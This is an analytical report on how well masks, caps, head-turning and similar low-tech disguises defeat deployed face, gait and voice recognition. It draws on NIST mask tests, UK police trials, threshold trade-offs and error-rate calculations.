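# How well low-tech countermeasures defeat deployed AI surveillance

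## How cameras and microphones identify people

Biometric recognition uses computers to tell people apart by their bodies, or by habits such as how they walk and speak. Police forces, border agencies, shops and transport companies run these systems on camera footage and sound recordings. Most systems use the face, some the voice, and a few the walk. Related software classifies what people are doing without identifying them.

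People have tried to stay anonymous by wearing masks, makeup, hats and printed clothing, and by changing their walk or disguising their voice. A countermeasure is anything a person wears or does to escape detection or identification by a surveillance system. It is low-tech if it takes no computing skill, no knowledge of the particular system and no access to it. A deployed system is one that a police force, agency or company (the operator) uses on the public, with its own cameras, settings and staff. Most research instead tests countermeasures against an algorithm alone, and one that defeats the algorithm may not defeat a deployed system. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, found that inventors had tested only 12 of 30 tools on any "real-world" system. Most of those systems were commercial recognition software, without an operator's cameras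 or staff.

### Face recognition step by step

A face recognition system works in a chain of steps, and a failure at any of them can prevent a match. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) lists four software steps: detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching. When police use such a system, a camera first captures the image, and after the matching step the system compares the match score with a threshold and a person reviews the result.

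The camera has to get a usable picture. A person can spoil the picture without knowing anything about the software, by looking down, turning away, or covering part of the face, which researchers call occlusion. Wenger and colleagues mention a Chinese artist who in 2020 used a map of street cameras to guide people past them with their heads turned.

Next, the software detects faces by scanning the picture and drawing a box around each one it finds. Poor light, a partly covered face or a strong expression can make this step fail. It is the best step to defeat for someone trying to stay anonymous, because the system can't analyse a face it hasn't found. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) makes this argument and adds that if detection works and only the later matching fails, a person can still recognise the cropped face. Its example was a social network that asked the uploader's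 friends to name the face. Some makeup designs are meant to prevent detection, as are some T-shirts with adversarial patterns, which are computed to make a particular recognition model fail.

Alignment finds the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to produce a front-on, evenly lit version of the face. Sunglasses and masks hide these landmarks.

A neural network then turns the aligned face into a template, a list of numbers that the system can compare with other lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers now train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting tens of millions of internal numbers so that the similarity score rises when a pair shows one person and falls when it shows two. The College of Policing's public explainer, *Live facial recognition*, describes the software as measuring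 features such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline, which fits the systems of fifty years ago better than today's. Because nobody now picks the features by hand, nobody can say in advance which part of the face a given template depends on, and only testing can show whether covering the jaw or the eyes is enough to prevent a match.

The system compares the new template with a gallery, its stored set of known people. A gallery of people whom the operator is looking for is a watchlist. One common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, *a* from the camera and *b* from the gallery:

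s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the system still detects the face, a mask, a pair of glasses or heavy makeup works by moving *a* away from *b*. The wearer can do little about *b*. Wenger and colleagues describe software that alters photographs before people post them online, to corrupt galleries later built from them. This is not a low-tech countermeasure, and it cannot alter photographs the police took themselves. London's Metropolitan Police compile their watchlist of about 17,000 people mainly from custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

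In the last steps, the system reports a match if the similarity score is above a threshold set by the operator, and a person checks the result. In a live police deployment, the system sends an alert to an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach. At an operation in central London in May 2026, Reuters watched officers question one man after an alert and let him go. About half an hour later they arrested another, who was wearing a hoodie and a black baseball cap. The arrest shows that a cap does not always prevent identification, but a single case can't show how often it does.

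The human check may not add much. The Federation of American Scientists points out that software often matches faces better than people do, and that its mistakes fall on the hard cases, where people struggle too. In live use, an officer can also reject a false alert but never sees the faces that the system failed to match. A failed match can take two forms. Petrelli and colleagues call it evasion when the system matches the wearer to no one in its database, and dodging when it matches the wearer to someone else. If that person is on a watchlist, dodging could leave the wearer worse off than showing a bare face.

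### Checks and searches

To unlock a phone or open a passport gate, the system makes a one-to-one check, comparing one face with one stored template. The person wants the check to succeed, so countermeasures rarely matter here. Police surveillance relies on one-to-many searches, which compare one face with every face in a gallery.

Live recognition searches faces as people pass a camera, which in Britain is typically on a police van or a lamppost, with signs nearby. Retrospective recognition searches recorded images from sources such as street cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) also describes "operator-initiated" recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone app to find out who they are. A disguise is unlikely to work in that case because the officer is standing a metre away.

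Live and retrospective face searches use similarity scores differently. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways of running a search. When there are too many searches for people to review, the system returns only matches that score above a threshold. In an investigation, the threshold is effectively zero, and a human reviewer goes through a list of the most similar faces. In thousands of mugshot searches, the right person came first on the list but scored too low to pass a working threshold. A disguise that lowered the score that far would defeat a live camera but could still leave its wearer at the top of a detective's list.

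According to the Home Office guide, all police forces in England and Wales use retrospective face recognition, and at least 13 had used live face recognition by December 2025. The Metropolitan Police told Reuters that their live cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned over 500,000 more in a trial that produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. In the United States, about one in ten police departments uses face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses it too.

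### The two errors and the threshold

The miss rate (in technical reports, the false negative identification rate) is the share of people in the gallery whom the system fails to match when it scans them. In one-to-one checks, it is called the false non-match rate. The false alert rate (the false positive identification rate) is the share of people not in the gallery whom the system wrongly matches to someone in it. A countermeasure succeeds when it makes the system miss the person wearing it.

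Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and figures from a recent test show the rate of exchange. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), scientists at Britain's measurement institute ran a live recognition program on video of 401 recruited people walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Suppose that 100 people on a watchlist of 18,000 walk past such a camera, together with 100,000 people who are not on it. At the laboratory's error rates the result would be roughly this:

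| Threshold | Watchlisted people missed, out of 100 | False alerts among 100,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | 120 |
| 50 | 8 | 52 |
| 55 | 11 | 17 |
| 60 | 13 | 5 |
| 63 | 17 | none in the test |

Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the highest removes nearly all the false alerts but almost triples the misses. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because they rest on only a few false alerts (seven at threshold 55, two at 60). The scientists also measured them on a watchlist of 180,000 and scaled them down, because the false alert rate grows roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, while the miss rate hardly changes.

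No threshold avoids both errors, because the scores of true and false matches overlap. Grother and colleagues trace the low scores of true matches to poor pictures and ageing, and the high scores of false matches to twins and lookalikes. A countermeasure lowers its wearer's score into that overlap. If a scarf and cap lower a wanted man's score from 70 to 52, a system with a threshold of 50 still reports him, but one with a threshold of 55 does not. A claim that something "defeats face recognition" therefore means little unless the threshold is known.

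Outsiders often do not know the match threshold, and operators change it. In September 2024 British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold for searches of the national custody database, which holds more than 19 million photographs, because a review had found more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces complained about the lost leads and that the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not say what the threshold is now. In an earlier American dispute, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80%, and it matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that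 police work called for a threshold of 99%.

Operators can also detect false alerts much more easily than missed matches. A false alert sends an officer to the wrong person, so it can be counted, and the Metropolitan Police counted 10 among their 3 million faces. A wanted person who passes without a match does not appear in the figures. To measure how often that happens, a tester has to send known people past the camera, as the National Physical Laboratory did. A low count of false alerts therefore does not show whether disguises work.

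### Gait, voice and behaviour

Gait recognition turns video of a person walking into a template and compares it with a gallery, as face recognition does. The usual input is a series of silhouettes. According to *GaitSnippet* (2025), these remove the texture of clothing and hold up at low resolution, which makes gait attractive at distances where a face is a blur. Other systems use the positions of the joints or a three-dimensional model of the body's surface, and *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces each frame to 184 numbers for the pose of the body and hands. A countermeasure has to suit the input, since a long coat alters the outline and a false limp alters the movement of the joints. Tests in *RobustGait* (2025) showed that accuracy also varies a good deal with the program that cuts the walker out of the background. There is little evidence of police use in 2026. In October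 Indian police identified a suspect by his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, according to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026). They used AI tools in the investigation, but it is unclear whether software or a detective recognised the walk. Vargas (2026), in *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk*, presented automated gait recognition as still to come.

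Speaker recognition extracts acoustic measurements from recorded speech, condenses them into a template and scores its similarity to another template, often with the cosine formula above. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) applies it to four-second stretches of speech. Disguising the voice changes the sound before any of these steps. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent. A good system achieves 0.39% on one standard test set. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against applying such figures to police work, because the template also holds traces of the words spoken, the microphone and the length of the recording, and a person's voice varies with health, mood and deliberate disguise. The police use it describes is mostly forensic comparison of a recording with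 a suspect's voice, rather than searching the voices of passers-by. Official bodies in China, India and Japan still describe making this comparison with spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy over time. In a 2019 survey of 39 forensic practitioners in 23 countries, 41% used automatic recognition, always alongside human analysis.

Behaviour detection software labels what people in a video are doing, such as falling, fighting or loitering, or raises an alarm. It does not identify them, so it needs no gallery of known people. It sorts posture and movement into categories its developers trained it on, or flags whatever is unusual for the place. Some systems judge emotional state from the face, and Petrelli and colleagues note that these can start from the same extracted features as face recognition. The software can miss events or raise false alarms. Hiding one's identity does not by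 itself prevent an alarm, because the software can still detect a masked person loitering. Public information on where operators use such software in 2026 is poor. Scotland's biometrics commissioner has called for a new surveillance strategy, arguing that AI analysis of camera footage has outgrown rules from 2011 (Liang, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*).

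## What counts as defeating a system in use

Someone who walks past a police camera in a scarf and isn't stopped has not necessarily defeated the system. Most people are on no watchlist, so the system would not have flagged them even without the scarf. Even if the person is wanted, the scarf may have made no difference, because deployed systems miss many people who don't cover their faces. A detective may also identify the person later from the recording.

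### Five outcomes

A countermeasure against face recognition can end in five ways that look like success to the person using it.

| Outcome | What happens | What the operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| No face detected | The software has nothing to search for | The recording |
| No match | The software searches the watchlist and reports nothing | The recording |
| Match to someone else | Staff get an alert with the wrong name | The alert, the recording and perhaps the wearer in person |
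| Match rejected by staff | Staff get an alert with the right name and dismiss it | The alert and the recording |
| No later identification | Nobody names the wearer from the recording | Nothing that leads to a name |

Suppose a woman on a watchlist passes a police van in a scarf. The software finds her face, scores it below the threshold and sends no alert. A month later, a detective investigating a theft nearby searches the footage, and her custody photograph comes up first in a list of similar faces. The scarf worked if she only wanted to get past the van without being stopped, but not if she wanted nobody to know she had been in that street. The outcome also depends on how long police keep the footage. Essex Police delete the biometric data of unmatched faces at once but keep the video for up to 31 days, and longer if it is evidence.

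In Southend in October 2024, after a false alert, Essex Police ran the day's footage through its facial recognition software again with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the second run flagged four more people who had walked past without an alert. They looked to staff like people on the watchlist, but staff could not be certain. At the error rates that the National Physical Laboratory measured for this software, a threshold of 40 would give about eight false alerts for a crowd of 39,401 and a watchlist of 1,322, so some or all of the four may have been lookalikes.

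A strict threshold does not always prevent a false match. In August 2025 the same force had three false alerts in nine days. One scored 55.19, just over the threshold, but another scored 75.46. In that case the watchlist photograph was a side view of a missing child, and the person officers stopped looked very similar.

Getting staff to reject a correct match is hard to plan because the wearer doesn't see the alert. In April 2025, an alert in Stratford, east London, led officers to a man wanted for a knifepoint robbery. He produced false identity documents and distorted his voice, but officers still identified him, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Violent offender jailed for eight years after live facial recognition stop*. Some alerts lead to no intervention even without such efforts. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) lists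 173 alerts over 22 deployments, which led to 143 interventions. Officers may have lost the other 30 people in the crowd or decided not to approach them.

The simplest way to prevent detection is to stay out of the camera's view. Essex Police announce the dates and places of nearly all deployments several days ahead, so avoiding those cameras only requires checking the force's website.

### How often the cameras miss an uncovered face

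The tests of British police systems measure only whether the software sends a correct alert at the time. They do not cover staff decisions or later searches. Even on that narrow question, their results differ widely.

The National Physical Laboratory has tested two facial recognition programs. In 2023 it reported on the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, and in March 2026 on the Corsight software that Essex Police use. Each recognised about 89% of people on the watchlist at a false alert rate of 0.017%. The two results are not fully independent, because the laboratory used the same method and data both times. In the summer of 2022, 401 recruited walkers made nearly 4,000 passes in front of police cameras over five days, and the scientists later ran the saved video through the Corsight software.

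Conditions favoured recognition. The National Physical Laboratory describes all five days as bright and sunny. The walkers' watchlist photographs met the police standard for custody pictures and were taken on the same day as the video. The organisers told people to walk normally but not to look down at their phones. The scientists acknowledged that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, but they wanted to know how well the software processes the faces it receives. The walkers could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did, but the results do not separate them from the rest. Even in these conditions, the share recognised varied from 84% on one day to 93% on another.

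The other test gave a much lower figure. In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past Essex Police cameras in live use on marked vans in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). They published the results in March 2026 as *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*. The sample was 2,251 observations (quoted in Briefly, *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*). At the force's threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). It was about ten percentage points more likely to recognise Black participants than white ones, so the chance of passing unrecognised depended partly on race.

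Two tests of software from the same company at the same threshold differ by almost 39 points. The threshold and the length of the watchlist can't explain the gap, and neither can chance, with thousands of passes in one test and over two thousand in the other. Weather may account for part of it, since February light is worse than July light, but the laboratory's best and worst days were only nine points apart.

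The most likely explanation is that the two teams tested different things. The laboratory used the Metropolitan Police's saved video and did not use Essex's cameras or vans. The Cambridge team tested the whole system on the street, where a badly placed camera, a blocked view or a blurred frame can make it miss a match. Corsight also changed its software after the Cambridge results, and it is unclear whether the laboratory tested the old or new version.

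These findings are not settled. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the committee advising Essex Police told the force not to ignore either result and suggested that the two teams meet to work out why their results differed. Until the difference is explained, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to what an Essex van achieved in early 2025, and 89% is closer to what the software can do with recent photographs and cooperative people walking past.

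Matching faces against real watchlists is harder than one would expect from either number. In their procedure for live recognition, Essex Police (2026) warn that people's faces may have changed since an old photograph was taken, and that taller people in a crowd can block the camera's view of shorter ones. Jennings adds that surgery, injury and growing up can also change a face, and that matching becomes less reliable when a child's picture is more than five years old.

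The baseline matters for every countermeasure in the rest of this report. If 100 people on a watchlist wore a scarf that had no effect, between 11 and 49 of them would still pass the camera without an alert, and each could sincerely believe that the scarf worked. Only a comparison of the same people at the same camera, with and without the scarf, can show whether the scarf has any effect.

### Why police count so few false alerts

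Police forces usually defend their systems by citing false alerts rather than missed faces. Their record on false alerts has improved a great deal since the early trials, when researchers found only eight correct matches out of 42 (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). At the laboratory's rate of 0.017%, the 3 million faces that the Metropolitan Police scanned in a year should have produced about 510 false alerts, but the force counted 10.

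A shorter watchlist would produce fewer false alerts, but the force's list is about as long as the one in the laboratory's Corsight calculation. To reduce false alerts from 510 to 10 by shortening the list alone, it would have to be cut to about 350 entries.

A higher threshold would also reduce false alerts. For Corsight's software, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate. At that pace, a fifty-fold cut would take about 20 points, though the few false alerts at the top of the scale suggest it could take less. The Metropolitan Police may well run NEC's software at a stricter setting than the laboratory did. If so, that setting partly explains their low count of false alerts, but it also makes the software miss more people.

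Essex makes a cleaner comparison, because the force used the software and threshold that the laboratory tested. Jennings reports 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments, with watchlists averaging about 2,000. At the laboratory's rate, scaled to watchlists of that length, the force would have had about 50 false alerts, but it counted four. The force's website gives 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments, which is hard to believe because one day in Southend accounted for 39,401. Since deployments resumed in April 2026, there have been no false alerts in 353,000 faces, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

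So list size and threshold don't fully explain the difference. Part of it is probably error in the laboratory's estimate, which is based on a few false alerts from three people and has a standard error three-quarters the size of the estimate. The make-up of the watchlist also matters. The laboratory's list had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and of women and men, while a police list contains whoever is wanted. At lower thresholds, where there were enough false alerts to compare groups, most were for Black women.

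The police count of false alerts may also be too low, because it includes only alerts that the operator or an officer decides are wrong. On one recent deployment, Essex Police recorded 16 alerts, all as correct, but only nine interventions. Nobody checked the other seven in person. Unchecked alerts like these could include a few errors, but not enough to explain the whole gap in Essex.

A disguise that works on an ordinary day may fail when the police are looking for someone dangerous, because they have room to lower the threshold. Essex Police accept up to one false alert per 1,000 faces. With a watchlist of 1,800, the laboratory's figures imply only about one per 3,400 at a threshold of 40, where the software missed fewer than 5% of listed people instead of 11%. However, the laboratory judged the system unfair to Black women at that setting, and the police's chief scientific adviser advised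 against going below 50 without exceptional need. The force's procedure still allows the officer in charge to lower the threshold for a particular operation, with written reasons.

### Walking past ten cameras

Most tests report the chance of recognition on a single pass. People who live in a city with many cameras pass them repeatedly, and the operator needs only one success. If the chance of recognition is *p* at each camera and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one recognition in *n* passes is

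1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a countermeasure cuts the chance of recognition to 30% per pass, someone who passes a camera ten times still has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of being recognised at least once, assuming the passes are independent.

The passes may not be independent, however. Suppose a mask hides the features the software needs to recognise some people but not others, and nothing else affects the result. Then 30 wearers in 100 are recognisable at every camera and the other 70 at none, so a wearer's chance of being recognised at least once is still 30% after ten cameras.

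The laboratory's data give some idea of where uncovered faces fall between these extremes. Each walker made about ten passes. If everyone had the same 89% chance of being recognised on each pass, individual recognition rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 18, so the misses cluster among people who are persistently hard for the software to recognise, while others are almost never missed. (A little of the clustering comes from the weather, since each person walked on only one day.) If misses clustered to the same degree among people using the 30% countermeasure, and individual chances followed a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions that vary between people), their chance of being recognised at least once in ten passes would be a little under 80%.

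Results for masks probably cluster more than that. The same cloth covers the same part of the face at every camera, and the software compares the visible part with the same photograph. Light, angle and distance still vary, so a wearer whose match score is near the threshold will be caught sooner or later, but one whose score is far below it may pass all ten cameras. This holds only while the cameras share the same software and settings and the mask stays on. Looking down depends on timing and has to succeed afresh at each camera, so it is much closer to the 97% case. Nobody appears to have measured either effect by repeatedly sending the same disguised people past deployed cameras, so this ranking is inferred from how the countermeasures work.

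### A face swap at a London station

The best-known recent defeat of such a system used software to alter the camera feed, rather than a mask or hat. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, put himself on a face recognition watchlist at a busy London station and walked through the monitored area while the software laid the actor Tom Cruise's face over his own. The system never flagged him, according to ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, which also reports that British police use the same system. Moore presented the test at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in 2026.

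Moore controlled much more than his appearance. He chose to be on the watchlist and knew when and where the search would happen. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* identifies the station as Waterloo and the software as Corsight's, and says that he had approached the station's security staff about a controlled test. Most importantly, he changed the video before the recognition software received it. Of the five outcomes, this was "no match", and anyone watching the screen would also have seen Cruise. The method was not a low-tech countermeasure, because it required face-swapping software and access to the video feed, which a passer-by does not have.

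## Masks and other face coverings

Unlike a face swap, a mask needs no access to the video. It hides the nose, mouth and chin, which can make detection, alignment or matching fail. Governments measured these effects on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic because border agencies wanted to identify travellers without asking them to uncover their faces. The best evidence on masks therefore comes from people who were not trying to avoid recognition.

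### The NIST tests of 2020

NIST ran the two largest tests. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in July, covers 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in November, adds 65 newer ones, for a total of 152.

Both tests used about a million portraits from applications for immigration benefits and 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. The researchers used software to draw a plain mask over the faces in the webcam pictures, then had each algorithm compare these one-to-one with the unmasked portraits. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it would wrongly accept one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The masked and unmasked versions of each webcam picture were otherwise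 identical, so any extra misses came from the mask.

Without masks, the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3% of people. With the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face, they missed about 5%. In July 2020, some other algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of bare faces missed between 20% and 50% of masked ones. Among the newer algorithms in November, that range was still 10% to 40%. How well a mask worked therefore depended on which algorithm was in use, and the wearer had no way of knowing that.

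Two algorithms from the November test, made by Deepglint and Cyberlink, show how much the results varied. Both rarely missed a bare face. The figures are the percentages of people each algorithm missed.

| Digital mask | Deepglint | Cyberlink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wide, light blue, below the nose | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Wide, light blue, over the nose | 2.4 | 13.7 |
| Wide, light blue, nearly to the eyes | 4.6 | 18.1 |
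| Round, light blue, over the nose | 1.4 | 10.2 |
| Wide, white, over the nose | 2.5 | 13.2 |
| Wide, black, over the nose | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Wide, red, over the nose | 2.3 | 42.9 |

Covering the nose makes a large difference. For the median algorithm in July, a mask below the nose multiplied the miss rate by about 10, one over the nose by 25, and one reaching nearly to the eyes by 36. For the median of the newer algorithms in November, the factors were about 6, 20 and 30. A mask worn under the nose gives almost no protection against software as good as Deepglint's. Shape matters less, though wide masks that stretch across the cheeks still caused about twice as many misses as rounder ones in July and one and a half times as many in November.

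Many algorithms missed more people in black and red masks than in white and light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not explain why. Colour hardly affected Deepglint's results, but Cyberlink's algorithm missed 13% of people in white masks and 43% of those in red. Someone who knew which algorithm a camera used could choose a mask colour to exploit this, but passers-by don't know which one it uses.

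These miss rates include faces for which the software made no template, often because it had not found the face. Many algorithms seldom failed in this way, but a few did so on nearly every masked picture. With most good software, therefore, a successful mask prevents a match after the system has found the face.

A mask rarely causes the software to match its wearer to someone else, and at a fixed threshold it usually lowered the false match rate a little. But when the person in the stored picture was masked as well, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. If police put a still of a masked suspect on a watchlist, other people in masks would probably set off more false alerts.

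Travellers can normally try again if an airport gate rejects them, but Ngan and colleagues warned that a second attempt may not help someone in a mask if the algorithm fails systematically. This fits the earlier inference that a mask tends to either work or fail at every camera running the same software.

Software improved quickly between the two reports. The median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the pre-pandemic ones, and some developers cut theirs roughly tenfold. An algorithm that the company Idemia submitted in October 2019 missed 65% of people in a wide, light-blue mask over the nose, while its July 2020 successor missed 5%. Deepglint's algorithm was still the best on masked faces in November 2020 even though it was a year old, so most of the progress in those months came from other developers catching up. In the October 2020 slides *Evaluation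 of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) estimated that masks had set face recognition back by two to three years.

### Real masks in a mock airport

NIST's software shaped a digital mask to each face, although a few did not fit realistically. The digital masks also could not affect a camera's exposure, as very dark or very light real masks can. The US Department of Homeland Security used real masks in a trial in Maryland in the autumn of 2020. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%* (2021), 582 volunteers from 60 countries took part over ten days. The organisers paired six camera systems with ten matching algorithms to make 60 configurations, and identified the volunteers one at a time in a rough simulation of an airport.

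*Facial Recognition Research Needs* (Vemury, 2020) reports that the six camera systems photographed volunteers with and without their own masks, which varied widely. In a separate set of pictures against a grey background, the volunteers also wore a black surgical mask, a blue surgical mask and a white KN95.

Without masks, the median configuration identified about 93% of people and the best about 100%. With masks, the median fell to about 77% and the best to about 96%. Biometric Update reported that the second-best result for masked faces was 91.9%, about four points below the best.

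The median configuration thus missed 23 people in 100 with masks and 7 without. Masks roughly tripled its misses, whereas a mask over the nose multiplied those of NIST's median algorithms by 20 or more. The multiple is smaller here because these systems had to take the picture as well as match it, and so missed far more bare faces to begin with. The difference between the two rates is more useful for judging whether a mask would have helped someone in 2020. An ordinary mask kept a typical system from identifying another 16 people in 100, even though they were cooperating.

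The department held another trial in 2021. Biometric Update reported that systems correctly matched people with darker skin 93% of the time and people with lighter skin 97% of the time, although the best system made no errors on darker skin. It is unclear whether the volunteers wore masks for that comparison, so the gap may have nothing to do with masks. NIST put off breaking down its 2020 mask results by demographic group. In the Cambridge test in Essex, the system recognised Black participants more often than white ones. These results do not show that a mask works better for one race than another.

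### Results since 2020

The 2020 figures describe software that is now at least six years old. NIST kept testing new algorithms on pictures of masked faces, and two companies have published their standings. Samsung SDS's *Brightics Visual Search Claims 6th Place in NIST FRVT “Face Mask Effects”* reports that the company's algorithm ranked sixth in September 2022, with a miss rate of 1.27%. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* reports that NIST had received 263 submissions by December 2023, and that the most accurate algorithm missed 0.60% of masked people and 0.13% of unmasked people.

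Both companies were advertising, but the figures they quoted were NIST's measurements. A bigger problem is that the 0.60% isn't directly comparable with the 5% from 2020. Neurotechnology describes five variants of digital mask, which may have been easier on average than the largest mask used in 2020. It also reports a false match rate of one in a million, which is ten times stricter and should make the software miss more people. A fairer comparison is with the 2.4% that Deepglint's algorithm missed in 2020 with an ordinary mask over the nose. On that basis, the best software of late 2023 missed about a quarter as many masked people. By then, a mask caused only about one extra miss in 200 one-to-one checks of cooperative travellers.

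Masks still make older face recognition software less accurate. *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested FaceNet, an older open model, on a gallery of 1,659 people. The right person came first in 96% of searches when the face was bare, but in only 59% when the pictures had digital masks. The researchers then added a step that detects a mask, takes the 100 most similar pictures in the gallery and compares only the upper part of the face. This raised the result for masked searches to 70%.

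This matters for retrospective searches, because a masked person can still appear high on a detective's list. The added step only reorders the first 100 pictures, so the right person must have been among them at least 70% of the time. A newer open model, ArcFace, did better. Che and colleagues give only its average over masked and unmasked searches. Even if it made no mistakes on unmasked faces, that average means it put the right person first in at least 74% of masked searches, and in at least 84% with the added step.

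### From a border check to a street camera

None of these results says how often a mask defeats a police camera in the street. NIST's mask reports cover only one-to-one checks, which Ngan and colleagues expected to give a first indication of how masks affect searches. The thresholds are very different. A false match rate of one in 100,000 may be tolerable at a passport gate, but with the Metropolitan Police's watchlist of about 17,000 it would produce a false alert for roughly one passer-by in six. To reach the 0.017% that the National Physical Laboratory measured, the false match rate for each comparison would have to be about a thousand times lower. (This treats a search as 17,000 separate comparisons, which is a simplification.)

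A threshold this strict should affect masked people most, because the mask has already lowered their scores. The 0.60% figure is therefore far too optimistic as a guide for operators of live systems. NIST planned a report on masked searches for early 2021, but its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, updated in March 2025, lists none and still gives the November 2020 report as the latest on masks.

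The people in NIST's pictures were also cooperating. An attendant pointed the webcam at them and most of them looked at it, whereas a street camera usually points down from above. In slides from June 2026, NIST's Grother describes a "capture envelope" of conditions in which face recognition should work, with limits of 5 degrees for turning or nodding the head and 8 degrees for tilting it. A camera 3.5 metres above the pavement views a face six metres away at a downward angle of about 18 degrees. Deployed systems recognise people at such angles, but a steep view distorts the eyes and forehead, which are all that a mask leaves visible.

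Covering part of the face causes more identification errors when the picture is also poor. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) added digital sunglasses to high-quality photographs and searched for the wearers in a small gallery. Sunglasses shifted the match scores about as much as strong blur did, and the two together shifted them almost twice as much. Errors increased much more sharply than the scores shifted. With one of the two open models tested, the wrong person ranked first for 0.5% of women in sunglasses, 0.2% of women in blurred pictures, and 4.5% of women in pictures with both.

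A moderate drop in score does no harm while true matches still score well above false ones, but a second drop of the same size pushes many true matches into the range where the two overlap. Masks probably follow the same pattern, in which case tests on clear photographs understate how well a mask works at night, in rain or at a distance. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) cites earlier tests in which even software designed for covered faces remained sensitive to the combination of accessory and lighting.

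NIST tested only plain, single-colour masks, so its results do not cover printed snoods. Someone suggested to the researchers that a person who always wears the same patterned mask would be easier to identify. The tests also left out goggles and human reviewers, who can correct the software when it misplaces a masked face.

*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a benchmark for face searches on video of people who are not cooperating. Running it on the same people with and without masks would be a much more realistic test of how well masks defeat surveillance.

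### When only the eyes show

A high mask or a balaclava leaves face recognition software with little more than the eyes and the skin around them. *Leveraging Large-Scale Face Datasets for Deep Periocular Recognition via Ocular Cropping* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information that region holds. The researchers trained three neural networks on 1.9 million pictures of single eyes and tested them on two kinds of photograph. They compared left and right eyes separately, then averaged the scores.

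On photographs of 368 people taken in uncontrolled conditions, the equal error rate for recognition from the eyes was 9% to 15%, compared with 3% to 6% for whole faces in earlier work. On selfies taken with a phone that guided people to line up their eyes on the screen, it was 1% to 2%. The eyes can therefore identify someone quite well in a sharp picture taken at arm's length. An officer with a phone app might get such a picture, but a camera on a lamppost usually won't.

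The equal error rate also makes the software look better than it would be on a street. A system that wrongly accepts 9% of strangers is useless for a watchlist of any length, and a usable threshold would miss many more than 9% of the people on it. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (Pararajasingham, 2026) gives an idea of how large that difference can be, using pictures of people in real masks. A model trained on the eye region scored a same-person pair above a different-person pair 92% of the time, and a model trained on the whole face did so 89% of the time. But at a threshold that accepted 1% of different-person pairs, the eye model accepted only 9% of same-person pairs and the whole-face model 26%. Two ways of combining the models each raised the share of same-person pairs accepted to about 30%.

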